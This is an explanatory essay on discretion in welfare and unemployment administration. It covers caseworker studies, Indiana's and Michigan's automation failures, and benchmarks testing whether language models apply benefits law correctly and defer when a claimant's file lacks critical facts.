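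Individual prejudice probably explains only part of the effect of race on sanctions. Fording, Soss and Schram (2011), in *Race and the Local Politics of Punishment*, found that this effect depended heavily on local politics and on how much control states gave local officials. This fits the criticism that Lipsky paid too little attention to the people above the caseworker.

### When departing from routine helped

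Studies of strictness and bias can only reveal faults in discretion, because they do not measure what a decision achieved. *Discretionary Trees* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2023) measured whether households became homeless again. It used records from St. Louis between 2007 and 2014, when caseworkers placed people in emergency shelter or transitional housing without an official formula.

To find out when caseworkers had used discretion, the researchers trained decision trees (flowcharts at most four questions deep) to predict where each household would normally be placed, based on facts such as income, age and calls to the homelessness hotline. One path, for example, predicted transitional housing for low-income men under 23. The researchers counted a placement as discretionary if it differed from the prediction, which happened in 3,065 of 12,546 cases, or about a quarter.

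Discretion has an unusual meaning here, because a caseworker who departed from the flowchart was departing from the service's habits, which no rule or ranking by need required. Most of the departures seem to have followed patterns too intricate for the flowchart's four questions to capture. Given one household that went to emergency shelter and one that did not, the flowchart correctly distinguished them 76 per cent of the time, while a more complex model did so 95 per cent of the time.

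In 688 cases the flowchart predicted emergency shelter and the caseworker gave transitional housing, which costs more and generally works better. Pokharel and colleagues estimated the benefit to each household as

benefit = chance of returning to homelessness after shelter − chance of returning after transitional housing

They then drew 1,000 random groups of 688 from the households the flowchart would have sent to shelter. The households the caseworkers chose had a higher average benefit than the random groups. The caseworkers had no such predictions to consult, so they appear to have noticed something that made certain families good candidates. The caseworkers also departed from routine mainly for less vulnerable households and kept to the usual placement for the most vulnerable.

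Another 749 households were predicted to get transitional housing but got shelter instead. Pokharel and colleagues stress that these households did not lose unusually much. But skilled caseworkers would have chosen households with little to lose, and on these estimates their choices were about as good as a lottery, so the evidence for skill comes only from the upgrades.

Even that evidence is limited, because a statistical model estimated from past cases how a family would have done in the other type of housing. If caseworkers tended to give transitional housing to people who were visibly coping, the estimated benefit of that housing may include success those people would have had anyway. The study is still reasonable evidence that caseworkers can know useful things that are missing from the file.

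Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, went back to St. Louis to look at when caseworkers departed from routine. They began with a theoretical caseworker who can override the standard placement only a limited number of times, because places are scarce and managers notice. Suppose she has one override left and two weeks to use it. Next week there is a 50 per cent chance that an override would help anyone, and when one helps, it cuts the chance of renewed homelessness by 10 points on average. Keeping the override is worth 5 points, so she should use it this week only for a household that would gain more than that. With more weeks and more overrides, the rule has the same form:

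use an override if gain now > (future value with k overrides left) − (future value with k − 1 left)

They proved that, for a broad family of distributions, how often she should use her overrides depends on how the possible gains are distributed, not on how large they are. She should wait for the most important cases if a few matter far more than the rest, but she may as well use her overrides early if the cases are fairly similar.

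The real caseworkers responded to scarcity. When 4.4 more households than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds that a caseworker would move someone down to shelter were 19 per cent lower. Two identical families could therefore get different answers because one arrived just after several rooms had come free. This is a sensible way to manage rooms, but a family that arrived a week too early might think it unfair. Caseworkers also departed from routine more often on Mondays, when the odds were 24 per cent higher than from Tuesday to Friday, although Pokharel and colleagues warn that people who have waited over a weekend may have different needs.

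In *When the State Meets the Street* (2017), the political theorist Bernardo Zacka tried to describe what a caseworker with good judgement is like, which none of these studies does. He had worked for eight months as a receptionist at an anti-poverty agency in the north-eastern United States. He argued that frontline workers have to be efficient, be fair, respond to the particular person and treat that person with respect, and that these demands conflict. In his view, good judgement means staying alert to all of them, but the pressure of the job tends to wear that alertness down. Some officials become indifferent and merely process people, some become enforcers who look for cheats, and others become carers who devote their time to a few clients.

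In the case of the worker whose pay fell from $35 to $25, the indifferent adjudicator would decide from the incomplete file. The enforcer would assume that the worker had wanted to quit anyway. The carer might spend all afternoon on the phone with the worker while forty other claimants waited. Each could write a determination that looked lawful, because the damage happens earlier, in what the official notices and asks. Zacka also saw value in an office where people have different dispositions and argue about hard cases, since they can correct one another. Replacing everyone with copies of a single model would remove those arguments as well as the inconsistency.

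### Why the SNAP error rate does not measure discretion

The US Department of Agriculture announced a national payment error rate of 10.62 per cent for SNAP in fiscal 2025 (USDA, 2026), slightly down from 10.93 per cent the year before. This does not mean that caseworkers are right about 89 per cent of the time, or that a model with a 5 per cent error rate would be twice as good.

The rate measures money, however, and it adds overpayments and underpayments together, so two states with the same rate may be making opposite mistakes. States review about 50,000 household files a year, and federal officials recheck roughly half of them, according to the broadcaster Fox 5 NY. The sample includes only households that receive benefits, so the rate leaves out people who were wrongly refused altogether.

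The rate also combines clients' mistakes, such as forgetting to report a new job, with officials' mistakes, such as typing the wrong rent. The Maxwell School's *Heflin Discusses SNAP Payment Errors in Newsweek Article* (2026) cites experts who say many errors have causes outside the agencies' control. Feeding America (2026), a network of food banks, blamed old technology and staff shortages for agencies' mistakes. Most of these errors concern incomes, household sizes and deductions, where a rule supplies one correct answer. A caseworker's reading of "good cause" could be wise or foolish without changing the rate much. From October 2027, states with error rates of 6 per cent or more will have to pay part of the cost of benefits, so they will have a strong reason to buy software that lowers the rate, whatever its effect on caseworkers' judgement.

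### Indiana's call centres

In 2006 Indiana gave IBM a ten-year contract worth $1.3 billion to automate much of the work of its welfare caseworkers, according to the Becker Friedman Institute. Families had previously dealt with a caseworker in a county office who knew their file. Under the new system they applied online or by phone, sent their documents to a central site, and spoke to whoever was free at a call centre. In *Automating Inequality* (2018), Virginia Eubanks described how a missing page or a missed call could end a case for "failure to cooperate". The state cancelled the contract in 2009.

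IBM's system had reached about two-thirds of the counties by then, so Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, could compare them with the rest, using records on nearly three million recipients. A year after automation, enrolment was down by 15 per cent in SNAP, 24 per cent in TANF and 4 per cent in Medicaid. The declines were larger in poorer counties. Medicaid enrolment stayed low long after the state dropped the system.

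Wu and Meyer also looked separately at new applicants and people already receiving benefits. New applicants who gave up or failed to get benefits tended to be less needy, which is roughly what a defender of paperwork would hope for. But among existing recipients, the needier ones were more likely to lose their benefits, a difference that an average over both groups would have hidden.

The eligibility rules had not changed, and the system did not reinterpret any vague terms, so the loss of discretion in the legal sense explains little of the harm. Wu and Meyer attribute the differences between programmes largely to the burden of recertification, the regular check in which recipients prove that they still qualify. These checks can do harm even in an ordinary office. In *Program Recertification Costs*, Homonoff and Somerville found that SNAP households were over 20 per cent less likely to recertify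 if their interviews were late in the month, which left less time to rebook a missed one.

Indiana mainly lost caseworkers' discretion to look for missing facts and delay a decision. A county caseworker who saw that a payslip was missing could phone the family and hold the file open for a few days. The new system treated the missing payslip as a reason to close the case. This was also a bad rule, because a missing document is very little evidence of whether someone is poor.

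### Michigan's fraud system

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to search claims for signs of fraud. Until August 2015, MiDAS could issue a fraud determination with no human involvement. Claimants who received a determination had to repay the benefits, plus interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount, and the state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

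Fraud requires intent, so finding it means judging what a person knew and meant. The system used easier tests instead. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court recounted claimants' allegations that when an employer reported a worker's pay for a whole quarter, the software could spread it evenly over every week. Suppose someone earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of the year, lost the job and claimed benefits from week seven. The software would show earnings of about $462 in each of the quarter's thirteen weeks, so the worker would seem to be hiding income while claiming benefits. The claimants alleged that the system then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person had stopped using, and treated ten days of silence as grounds for finding fraud.

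The agency later reviewed 22,427 of the determinations that the software had made alone and found that 20,965 (93 per cent) were wrong.

A bad rule, missing facts and the loss of discretion all contributed, but the bad rule came first. Averaging pay over weeks when the claimant didn't work gives a wrong answer however carefully an official does it, and failing to reply is poor evidence of guilt. Missing facts made the problem much worse, because a single call to the employer would have cleared up many cases. A caseworker with the authority to decide about intent might have made that call, so the loss of discretion removed the last chance to catch the error.

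Involving employees did not reliably prevent errors, though. In another group of Michigan fraud cases, employees took some part in the decisions, and the agency found that about 44 per cent of these were wrong too.

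## Do models get benefits rules right?

Michigan's software went wrong mainly because it applied a bad test for fraud, and a language model that misread the law would do the same kind of damage. If a model put the Colorado worker's claim under the provision on prevailing rates of pay, even a sensible reading of the word "unreasonable" would not matter. So it makes sense to check whether a model can find the right provisions and apply them where the law is clear before asking about its judgement.

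SARA, a dataset from 2020, pairs sections of the US tax code with short invented cases. The language models of the time did badly on it, although its creators wrote a program by hand that could solve the whole task. LegalBench followed in 2023 with a much wider range of legal reasoning tasks. According to Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 had the top score on 1 October, 88.56 per cent, and the next two models were within 0.3 points of it. Most of the tasks are short and self-contained, whereas someone deciding a benefits claim may have to find one passage in a manual of several hundred pages that changes every year.

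### Advice about SNAP

Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, built these difficulties into its *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), a test with 459 scenarios about SNAP drawn from all 50 states, Guam and the Virgin Islands. Each scenario has an opening question, such as whether a one-time work bonus affects eligibility in Indiana, and some background that the claimant reveals only in conversation, such as the size of the bonus. SNAP policy experts approved a list of criteria, usually six or seven, for a good answer to each question. A model's score is the share of criteria that its answers meet. Vals AI based its published scores on 230 of the scenarios, picked at random.

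In the test, GPT-5.5 plays the claimant and Claude Opus 4.7 marks the answers. When Vals AI compared Claude's marking with an expert's on 124 criteria, the two agreed on 80.6 per cent. Claude marked 15 criteria as failed that the expert had passed, and did the reverse on only 7, so the published scores may be a few points too low, though the check covered only 20 answers.

The models answered under four conditions. They gave either a single answer or had a conversation with the simulated claimant, and they did each with and without web search. Vals AI first published results on 9 June 2026 and later replaced them with a revised version, whose averages are quite different:

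| Condition | Original version, 13 models | Revised version, 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer, no search | 42.9% | 28.2% |
| Single answer with search | 49.5% | 32.7% |
| Conversation, no search | 50.0% | 52.7% |
| Conversation with search | 56.3% | 58.4% |

The slightly different set of models explains little of the change. Claude Opus 4.8, which is in both versions, scored 53.1 per cent in the original and 36.6 per cent in the revised version when giving a single answer without search. In the original, conversation and search each add about 7 points. In the revised version, conversation adds about 24 points and search only 4 or 5. Both versions support the claim that conversation helps, but it is hard to be confident about how much more it helps than search.

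Vals AI attributes the gain from conversation to models asking questions as a good caseworker would. The sample conversation on its website doesn't fit this explanation very well. A claimant in Missouri wants to know how long SNAP benefits stay on their card after they lose eligibility, and the model never asks them anything. All the follow-up questions come from the simulated claimant, played by GPT-5.5, whose notes for the part included the correct Missouri rule. It first asks whether the model knows for sure which of two methods Missouri uses, which the model had left open. Some of the gain may come from follow-up questions that are better informed than a real claimant's would be.

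The model's advice in that conversation was sensible. It found the federal rule that states must remove unused benefits after 274 days, and explained that a state can count either from the last activity on the account or from the date it issued each month's benefits. Missouri counts from the date of issue. The model could not find this, partly because the state keeps its internal policy memos behind a password, so it said it didn't know and told the claimant to plan for the stricter method. The advice met three of the five criteria, but a claimant who followed it would have lost no money.

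By 12 October, Vals AI had run 50 models with both search and conversation. Claude Opus 5 led with 76.93 per cent, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 74.90 and Meta's Wonder Full with 73.75. The best of the twelve models in the revised study had scored 68.1. Claude Opus 5 is still first on Vals AI's *Vals Public Sector* page, whose latest news is dated 12 November. The top score is similar in immigration law, where Claude Fable 5.1 led in late October with 75.44 per cent on the 262 expert-written questions in Vals AI's *Immigration Bench* (2026).

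The model met 77 per cent of the criteria, which does not mean that about three-quarters of claimants would get a correct answer. If each question had seven criteria and the model had an independent 77 per cent chance of meeting each one, it would meet all seven for only 16 per cent of questions. The real figure is probably higher, because a model tends to do well on some questions and badly on others. Some criteria are also minor, such as warning a claimant against letting a large balance build up on the card.

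Accuracy is also only loosely related to price. Claude Opus 5 cost $3.95 and took half an hour of working time per question, while Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Flash scored 67.59 per cent at 3 cents a question. More searching didn't reliably produce better answers either. Kimi K2.6 ran about 58 searches per question and scored 56.6 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.8 ran about 19 and scored 68.1. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse with search than without it.

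Public Benefits Bench tests only the advice that models give to claimants. A model working inside an agency would also have to decide whether a claimant was eligible, and could not tell them to phone the office and check. But it could read the manuals and memos that Missouri keeps behind a password, which should make some of these questions much easier. Vals AI gives no score for human caseworkers on the same questions, so it is unclear how far below them the models are.

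### Why some questions were harder

Vals AI's experts found that models struggled with local office practice, recent changes in the law, and questions where several rules interact.

Local practice is hard for models because much of it is unpublished. What happens after a missed interview, or how to replace a lost benefits card, can depend on the claimant's office, and searching won't find a procedure that the office has never put online. The Missouri conversation is a clear example. The averages in the revised version show this difficulty less clearly. Models scored about 60 per cent on both card and interview questions, slightly above their overall average of 58.4. They also did almost as well in states where counties run SNAP (a median of 57.9 per cent) as in states that run it centrally (59.9).

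Models have trouble with recent rule changes because most of the text they learn from predates them. The July 2025 law that made work a condition of Medicaid also tightened SNAP's work requirements and restricted which immigrants qualify. Models averaged 51.7 per cent on questions about citizenship and immigration status, and 59.6 per cent on work requirements. Vals AI suspects that people wrote far more about the work requirements, which gave newer models more to learn from. This is only a reasonable guess, because there were just six questions about immigration status.

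The evidence is better for interacting rules, because questions about them were common. Models averaged 54.8 per cent on 43 questions about income and 55.1 per cent on 22 about who belongs to the household. Suppose a claimant's brother moves in. Whether he counts as part of the household depends largely on whether the two buy and prepare food together. If he counts, so do his wages, but the larger household has a higher income limit. If he is also disabled, different limits and deductions apply. If a model has a 90 per cent chance of getting each of five such steps right, and its errors are independent, it has only a 59 per cent chance of getting all five right.

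The lowest averages were for denials (41.2 per cent) and fraud (41.5 per cent), both important to an agency. But only three questions covered denials and only six covered fraud, so one badly worded scenario could account for much of the result.

### Calculating the amount

Models do much better when the answer is a number. *PolicyBench* (2026) tests how well they calculate taxes and benefits for 100 American households. An answer counts as correct if it exactly matches the result from software made by PolicyEngine, which also runs the benchmark. On 30 September, GPT-6 Sol led 46 models with 95.0 per cent, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 93.7. GPT-6 Luna scored 92.1 and cost a fifth of a cent per household.

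GPT-6 Sol came 40th out of 50 on Public Benefits Bench, with 56.63 per cent. Claude Opus 5 led that test but came 20th on PolicyBench, with 84.0 per cent. Its lower rank on PolicyBench was partly due to a setting that switched off its extended reasoning, and it scored 90.0 per cent in a rerun with the reasoning on. Even so, the two tests seem to measure different abilities. An agency that chose a model for its arithmetic could end up with one that gives poor advice, or the reverse.

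PolicyEngine's own software would score 100 per cent on PolicyBench, because its output is the answer key. This limits the test, since a model that got the law right would be marked wrong wherever the software was mistaken. An agency with working software also may not need a model to do the sums. The model could instead do tasks that ordinary software does badly, such as reading documents and talking to claimants, and leave the calculation to fixed code.

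### An agent that asks the questions

Toles, Balwani and colleagues (2025), in *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making*, tried a design of this sort. Their test, BeNYfits, uses the eligibility requirements of 82 programmes in New York City, including tax credits, housing, child care and food assistance. An agent receives the requirements for several programmes and questions a simulated user about their household of up to six people. After each reply, the agent says whether it knows enough to decide. When it says yes, it predicts for each programme whether anyone in the household qualifies. Many of the programmes depend on the same facts, such as age and income, so a good agent asks about each fact once.

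Simple accuracy would be a misleading measure here. In the set of households meant to resemble the city's population, only 15.5 per cent of the pairings of a household with a programme were eligible, so an agent that said no to everyone would be right about 85 per cent of the time. Toles and colleagues therefore used a measure called F1, which combines precision (the share of the agent's yes answers that are correct) with recall (the share of eligible cases that it finds):

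F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 20 of 100 cases are eligible, and an agent approves 25, 15 of them correctly. Its precision is 60 per cent and its recall is 75 per cent, so its F1 is about 67. An agent that rejected every case would have an F1 of zero.

GPT-4o, writing out its reasoning before each step, scored 35.7, slightly below the 36.3 for random guessing. The agents often asked about the user but not the rest of the household, mixed up family members, or asked how old a child was without checking that there was one. The task was not especially hard for a person. One of the researchers took the agent's place for 39 decisions and got 89.7 per cent of them right.

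The researchers then had GPT-4o write a short computer program for each programme's requirements before the conversation began. The agent runs this program on a household record that starts empty. The program stops at the first missing fact it needs, such as whether the user is homeless. A model writes a question about that fact, converts the reply into a value such as "yes", and stores it in the record. The program then runs again, and these steps repeat until it returns an answer. With this method, GPT-4o's F1 rose to 55.6, while the average number of questions rose only from 15.8 to 16.5.

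The study tested only GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and two sizes of Llama 3.1, so the low scores are weak evidence about current models. A stronger model might also gain less from the program because it would be better at keeping track of a household unaided. Even the improved agent found only 39 per cent of the eligible cases in a set of households chosen to cover as many different ways of qualifying or not qualifying as possible. Toles and colleagues advised against letting such a system make the final decision at any step.

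### Turning policy manuals into code

It is risky to base a benefits decision on a program that a model wrote minutes before the interview. A more cautious approach is to write the code once and have experts check it. Supporters of "rules as code" want governments to publish an official version of each regulation that computers can run, alongside the ordinary text. *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, published by the Digital Government Hub in March 2025, describes four experiments in which Georgetown University researchers tested how far models could help produce such versions of SNAP and Medicaid policy. Most of the testing used GPT-4o.

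They first asked GPT-4o and the 2024 ChatGPT and Gemini chatbots questions about eligibility. The answers scored over 4 out of 5 for being current and specific to the state, but only about 3 for completeness, and the wrong answers were worded as confidently as the right ones.

In the next experiment, GPT-4o answered using the states' policy manuals. These were too long for it to read at once, so a search system picked out passages that seemed relevant to each question. The answers were mostly accurate but still left a lot out, and at least one was badly wrong. When asked who is eligible for SNAP in Georgia, GPT-4o listed being aged 53 to 59, being fit for employment and volunteering for a work programme. It seems to have taken passages about particular groups of recipients for the general test, which is much the same mistake as the Industrial Commission made in the supermarket worker's case.

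GPT-4o did better when the researchers gave it a form to fill in. The form listed rules that every state has, such as income limits by family size, and GPT-4o had to supply the values for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. Working from memory, it got none of the income or asset limits right for any state, although it did well on rules that are the same nationwide. When given passages from the manuals, it filled in nearly everything correctly. One of its few errors was about how long Georgia certifies a household before it must reapply. The researchers' database was missing that text, and GPT-4o gave a wrong value instead of leaving the entry blank.

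In the last experiment, GPT-4o had to write a program that decides whether a SNAP applicant in Georgia must register for work. With a simple instruction, it wrote code that crashed because it relied on a fact about schooling that the program never collected. Detailed instructions produced the best code, but it was only partly correct. The code got worse, contrary to the researchers' hopes, when GPT-4o first summarized the policy and then outlined the logic, because each stage lost detail. For example, the policy exempts people who care for a young child or an incapacitated person, but the outline exempted every carer.

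Current models write far better code than GPT-4o, so these bugs may well be gone. The misreadings of policy are more worrying, because code that exempts every carer runs without errors but consistently gives the wrong answer. Someone who knows the policy has to notice the mistake. The Georgetown researchers concluded that people should review the output, and noted that they had no test cases from policy experts to check it against.

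### What a hybrid can decide

Together, these pieces suggest a system for handling a SNAP claim. A model drafts the table of limits and deductions from the state's manual, and a policy expert corrects it. When a claim arrives, a model reads the payslips and the lease and fills in a record, which is then processed by code. If a payslip shows $450 a week, the code multiplies it by 4.3, the usual conversion, to get $1,935 a month. It then subtracts the deductions and compares the result with the limit. The agency can test the code on thousands of invented households before using it, and can show a claimant which line led to a refusal.

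This design suits rules. It can also help find the right provision, since code can check every provision on a list each time. Colorado's software could check the pay-cut claim against all three provisions that might apply, including the one on working conditions. But the list and each test on it have to be right, since fixed code would apply a bad test like Michigan's just as consistently as a good one.

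Filling in the record takes some judgement too. Before a model can give the code a number for monthly income, somebody has to decide whether the $200 the claimant's mother sent in March was income or a loan. Mistakes at this stage are easy to miss because the arithmetic that follows is correct.

Missing facts are a further problem. The program that GPT-4o wrote for BeNYfits can tell that an entry is blank, but Toles and colleagues found that it couldn't continue if the user replied "I don't know". Claimants often don't know, for instance, whether their employer cut everyone's pay. An agency could add an instruction for such cases, such as contacting the employer, but it would have to decide in advance which missing facts justify a delay.

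The BeNYfits researchers also edited out ambiguous phrases such as "may be eligible" beforehand, which made their test fairer but removed most of the open texture. Code for Colorado's provision on pay cuts could not avoid open texture. The software can calculate the size of the cut and compare the new wage with the local range, but it will eventually need an entry for whether the cut was unreasonable. The programmer could replace that entry with a percentage, but that would turn the standard into a rule. Otherwise a caseworker or a model has to make the judgement outside the code. The same is true of deciding whether to make an exception, and of choosing which of two families gets the vacant place in transitional housing, unless someone with authority has already written down how to choose.

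## Do models notice when the facts are too thin to decide?

Ordinary code stops when it reaches an empty entry in a claimant's record, but a language model that decides claims directly has no such safeguard. It can write a fluent determination about the Colorado pay cut even if the file contains nothing about the worker's colleagues, so somebody has to check whether it declines to decide when the file lacks the facts it needs.

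Afane and colleagues ran this check with Colorado's labour department, which gave them the internal guidance it uses to train adjudicators. They wrote 250 questions about the state's unemployment law, covering matters such as resignations, dismissals for misconduct and availability for work. They withheld one to four critical facts from 56 per cent of the questions, so that the right answer was "inconclusive". In one pair of cases, a worker has lost a job over drug use at work. The complete version addresses all five of the statute's requirements, and the other leaves one out.

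They tested four systems from late 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 and NotebookLM, Google's tool for answering questions about uploaded documents. Each received the same statutes, regulations and guidance with every question, so missing legal material was unlikely to explain a failure to defer.

The systems gave the right answer in 84 to 90 per cent of complete cases. In incomplete cases they deferred only 15 per cent of the time on average, from 8 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM to 30 per cent for GPT 5.2. Cases with a single missing fact were especially hard, and Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM got 7 per cent of them right. GPT 5.2 deferred in 70 per cent of cases with four missing facts.

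Sonnet 4.5 found the claimant ineligible in 94 of 139 incomplete cases (68 per cent), although none of them contained a disqualifying fact. An adjudicator is supposed to look for the missing evidence before deciding. Still, deciding against the claimant has some logic, since a party who fails to prove a required point in court often loses.

The prompt probably explains part of the result, because it asked for a "clear determination" in one paragraph and did not mention that a case could be inconclusive. An agency could easily write better instructions, so the researchers tested some next.

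### The price of caution

The new prompt told the models to answer "inconclusive" if critical information was missing, to specify what was missing, and to assume nothing unstated. It also told them to take for granted that the claimant was available for work, so that they would not defer over routine matters.

| Model | Complete cases, first prompt | Complete cases, new prompt | Incomplete cases, first prompt | Incomplete cases, new prompt |
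|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 90% | 8% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 88% | 15% | 65% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 68% | 30% | 90% |

GPT 5.2 became very good at spotting incomplete cases but began to get many complete ones wrong. Afane and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between deciding cases and deferring them. Sonnet 4.5 improved on both kinds of case but still decided more than half of the claims it should have left open.

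Whether the new prompt is worth using with GPT 5.2 depends on how many claims arrive incomplete. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in the same department, in which adjudicators asked for more facts in 87 per cent of claims. At that rate, for every 100 claims, the new prompt would reduce GPT 5.2's premature decisions from about 61 to 9, while its errors on complete claims would rise only from 2 to 4. If 10 claims in 100 were incomplete, premature decisions would fall from 7 to 1, but errors on complete claims would rise from about 14 to 29.

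The true share of incomplete claims may be lower than 87 per cent. The trial used only claims that began as resignations, which tend to need more explanation than undisputed layoffs. Adjudicators can also ask for facts that turn out not to matter. These needless questions do some harm, because fact-finding can take weeks and the claimant may have no income in the meantime.

More elaborate reasoning did not remove the trade-off. The researchers gave GPT 5.2 the new prompt again and had it write out its reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought prompting). It got 87 per cent of complete cases right but only 57 per cent of incomplete ones, so the extra reasoning undid much of the benefit of telling it to defer. The researchers also tried a technique that explores several lines of reasoning, with added instructions to look for gaps. Accuracy was 96 per cent on incomplete cases but only 53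 per cent on complete ones.

### A checklist before the decision

Afane and colleagues' own remedy is called SPEC, for Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists. A search step first copies out the relevant passages of the statutes, guidance and case law. Three agents then work in turn, each of them Sonnet 4.5 with different instructions:

1. The first agent lists what the law requires, including the elements of the statute, the matters an adjudicator should consider and any principles from past cases. It does not assess the claim.
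2. The second agent compares each item with the facts. It marks the item as satisfied and quotes the relevant passage, or marks it as unaddressed and says whether the gap could affect the outcome.
3. The third agent reviews this work and can overturn it. It also considers whether a missing fact follows reasonably from the facts in the file.

If no critical gap remains, the system makes a determination. Otherwise it answers "inconclusive" and lists the information it needs. The researchers express the idea as a set:

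G = {r ∈ R : the facts F do not satisfy r}

The system should decide a claim only if the claim contains the facts needed to assess every legal requirement.

The formula would defer too often if applied literally. If the file shows that the worker gladly accepted the pay cut, the requirement of an objection is not met, so the formula would defer, but the adjudicator should deny the claim rather than send another questionnaire. The formula also treats a trivial gap in the facts like a vital one. The second and third agents have to draw these distinctions, so SPEC still relies on a model's judgement about which facts matter.

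SPEC seems to have done fairly well. It got 89 per cent of both complete and incomplete cases right, including 90 per cent of those in which the claimant was ineligible. Its accuracy on incomplete cases ranged from 83 to 100 per cent, depending on how many facts were missing.

The researchers also removed parts of SPEC to see which ones mattered. When one agent did all three jobs in a single pass, accuracy on incomplete cases fell to 75 per cent. It was 73 per cent when one agent both made the list and checked it, and 70 per cent when one agent both checked and reviewed. When fixed instructions replaced the ones SPEC writes for each question, accuracy on incomplete cases fell only to 83 per cent. Accuracy on complete cases stayed between 83 and 86 per cent in all these tests.

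Afane and colleagues conclude that the reviewing agent contributes most, but that is hard to tell from 139 incomplete cases, because differences of three or five points could easily be chance. The larger gaps are more informative. Sonnet 4.5 scored 44 per cent when only told to defer and 75 per cent when a single agent had to work through a checklist. Making the list therefore seems to provide most of the gain, with the rest coming from dividing the work between agents.

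### The pay cut on the checklist

For the worker whose pay fell from $35 to $25, SPEC's steps would produce something like this:

| Item | What the file contains | Likely mark |
|---|---|---|
| The employer cut the worker's pay | $35 to $25, permanently | Satisfied |
| The worker objected | Nothing | Critical gap |
| The worker did not accept the new terms | The worker quit within a week | Reasonable inference |
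| Whether colleagues had the same cut | Nothing | Critical gap |
| Whether colleagues accepted it | Nothing | Critical gap |
| The employer's finances | A remark about budget constraints | Needs detail |
| The state of the economy | Nothing | The agency can look this up |
| Loss of overtime or a shift premium | The cut was to the hourly rate | Not relevant |

The system would answer "inconclusive" and propose questions about the objection, the colleagues and the employer's finances, which is roughly what a careful adjudicator would do.

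SPEC helps less once the model has the answers. The model then has to judge whether the cut was unreasonable, and a complete checklist gives no guidance on how to weigh the facts.

A checklist can also leave out the fact that decides the case. The lack of any warning decided the supermarket worker's case, but the statute does not list it. SPEC would check for such a fact only if the guidance mentioned her case or something similar.

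### Real files

Afane and colleagues built both the test and the remedy, so they could fit SPEC's instructions to the kinds of gap they had put in the cases. But they gave the competing models much of the same advice in the new prompt, which makes the comparison fairer. Cases written by someone else would be a better test of SPEC.

SPEC's balance between the two kinds of case also depended partly on the model. SPEC was again more cautious with GPT 5.2 than with Sonnet 4.5, and it decided more readily with Gemini 3. An agency that changed models would have to retest the whole system.

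The researchers suggest that SPEC's advantage would probably be larger in practice, since adjudicators sought more facts in 87 per cent of claims. That is true compared with the models' first results, but GPT 5.2 with the new prompt would score about 87 per cent on that mix of claims, only two points below SPEC. A system that answered "inconclusive" to every claim, and so never paid anyone, would get the same score. Agencies should therefore look separately at results for claims with enough facts to decide and claims without.

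The biggest problem, which Afane and colleagues acknowledge, is that they removed facts entirely from complete cases. Real files are messier. A worker may remember telling a supervisor that nobody could live on $25 an hour, while the supervisor remembers only some grumbling. The file then contains evidence of an objection, but that evidence is vague and disputed.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares missing and conflicting information directly. The study tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces, with tools for jobs such as searching records, sending email and transferring money. In each pair, the agent should complete one task. The other differs by one change that makes going ahead a mistake, such as a document whose version is listed as 2024 in its own data but 2025 in the official register. An agent gets credit only if it handles both tasks correctly,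 so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

On average, the models got 51 per cent of pairs right when the change removed a detail, but only 28 per cent when it added conflicting evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 did best on conflicting evidence, with 40 per cent. This suggests that testing models only on deleted facts would overstate how well they handle disputed ones.

The evidence on this is mixed. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), models handled explicit conflicts far better than missing information. Those conflicts were stated in the instructions, which may make them easier to notice than a disagreement between two records. But the models Liu and colleagues tested also did badly with contradictory instructions, averaging 33 per cent, so where the conflict appears cannot fully explain the results.

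### Is the problem peculiar to law?

Models have similar trouble outside law. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models, most of them from 2024, on questions without a definite answer. One question asks how much of a prescribed drug to give a dog and states the dose in milligrams per kilogram, but omits the dog's weight. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones at abstaining from an answer. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24 per cent less, on average, than their counterparts without it.

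Knowing what to ask is a separate skill from noticing that information is missing. *QuestBench* (2025) tested whether models could choose the question that would supply the missing information in a problem. OpenAI's o1-preview chose correctly for 91 per cent of school maths problems but only 50 per cent of logic puzzles. Legal claims may be more like the logic puzzles, because whether one fact matters can depend on several others.

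The models often seem to notice the gap and answer anyway. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found that 83 people were better than open models at recognising unanswerable questions. But the models typically identified the missing information within the first quarter of their written reasoning, then carried on. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can internally recognise whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it. Liu and colleagues saw something similar in agents that met a problem partway through a task. In 74 per cent of the failures, the agent had already received the information that should have stopped it.

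If so, training could help a good deal. Tsvilodub and colleagues rewarded small models for working out whether a task contained enough information and then stopping. This improved abstention by 14.7 per cent on average without making the models worse at answering complete questions.

Developers' choices may also explain some of the differences between models in the Colorado cases. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave models vague office tasks and a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash never. GPT-5.2 was also more likely than Sonnet 4.5 to defer in the unemployment cases, which suggests a general habit of deferring more than an understanding of Colorado law.

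### Newer models

Some newer models have improved a great deal. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that write software and database queries from instructions with missing, ambiguous or contradictory details. The agents can ask a simulated colleague questions. In the April results, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91 per cent of the database tasks within three attempts when it had full information, and 39 per cent when it had to decide for itself what to ask.

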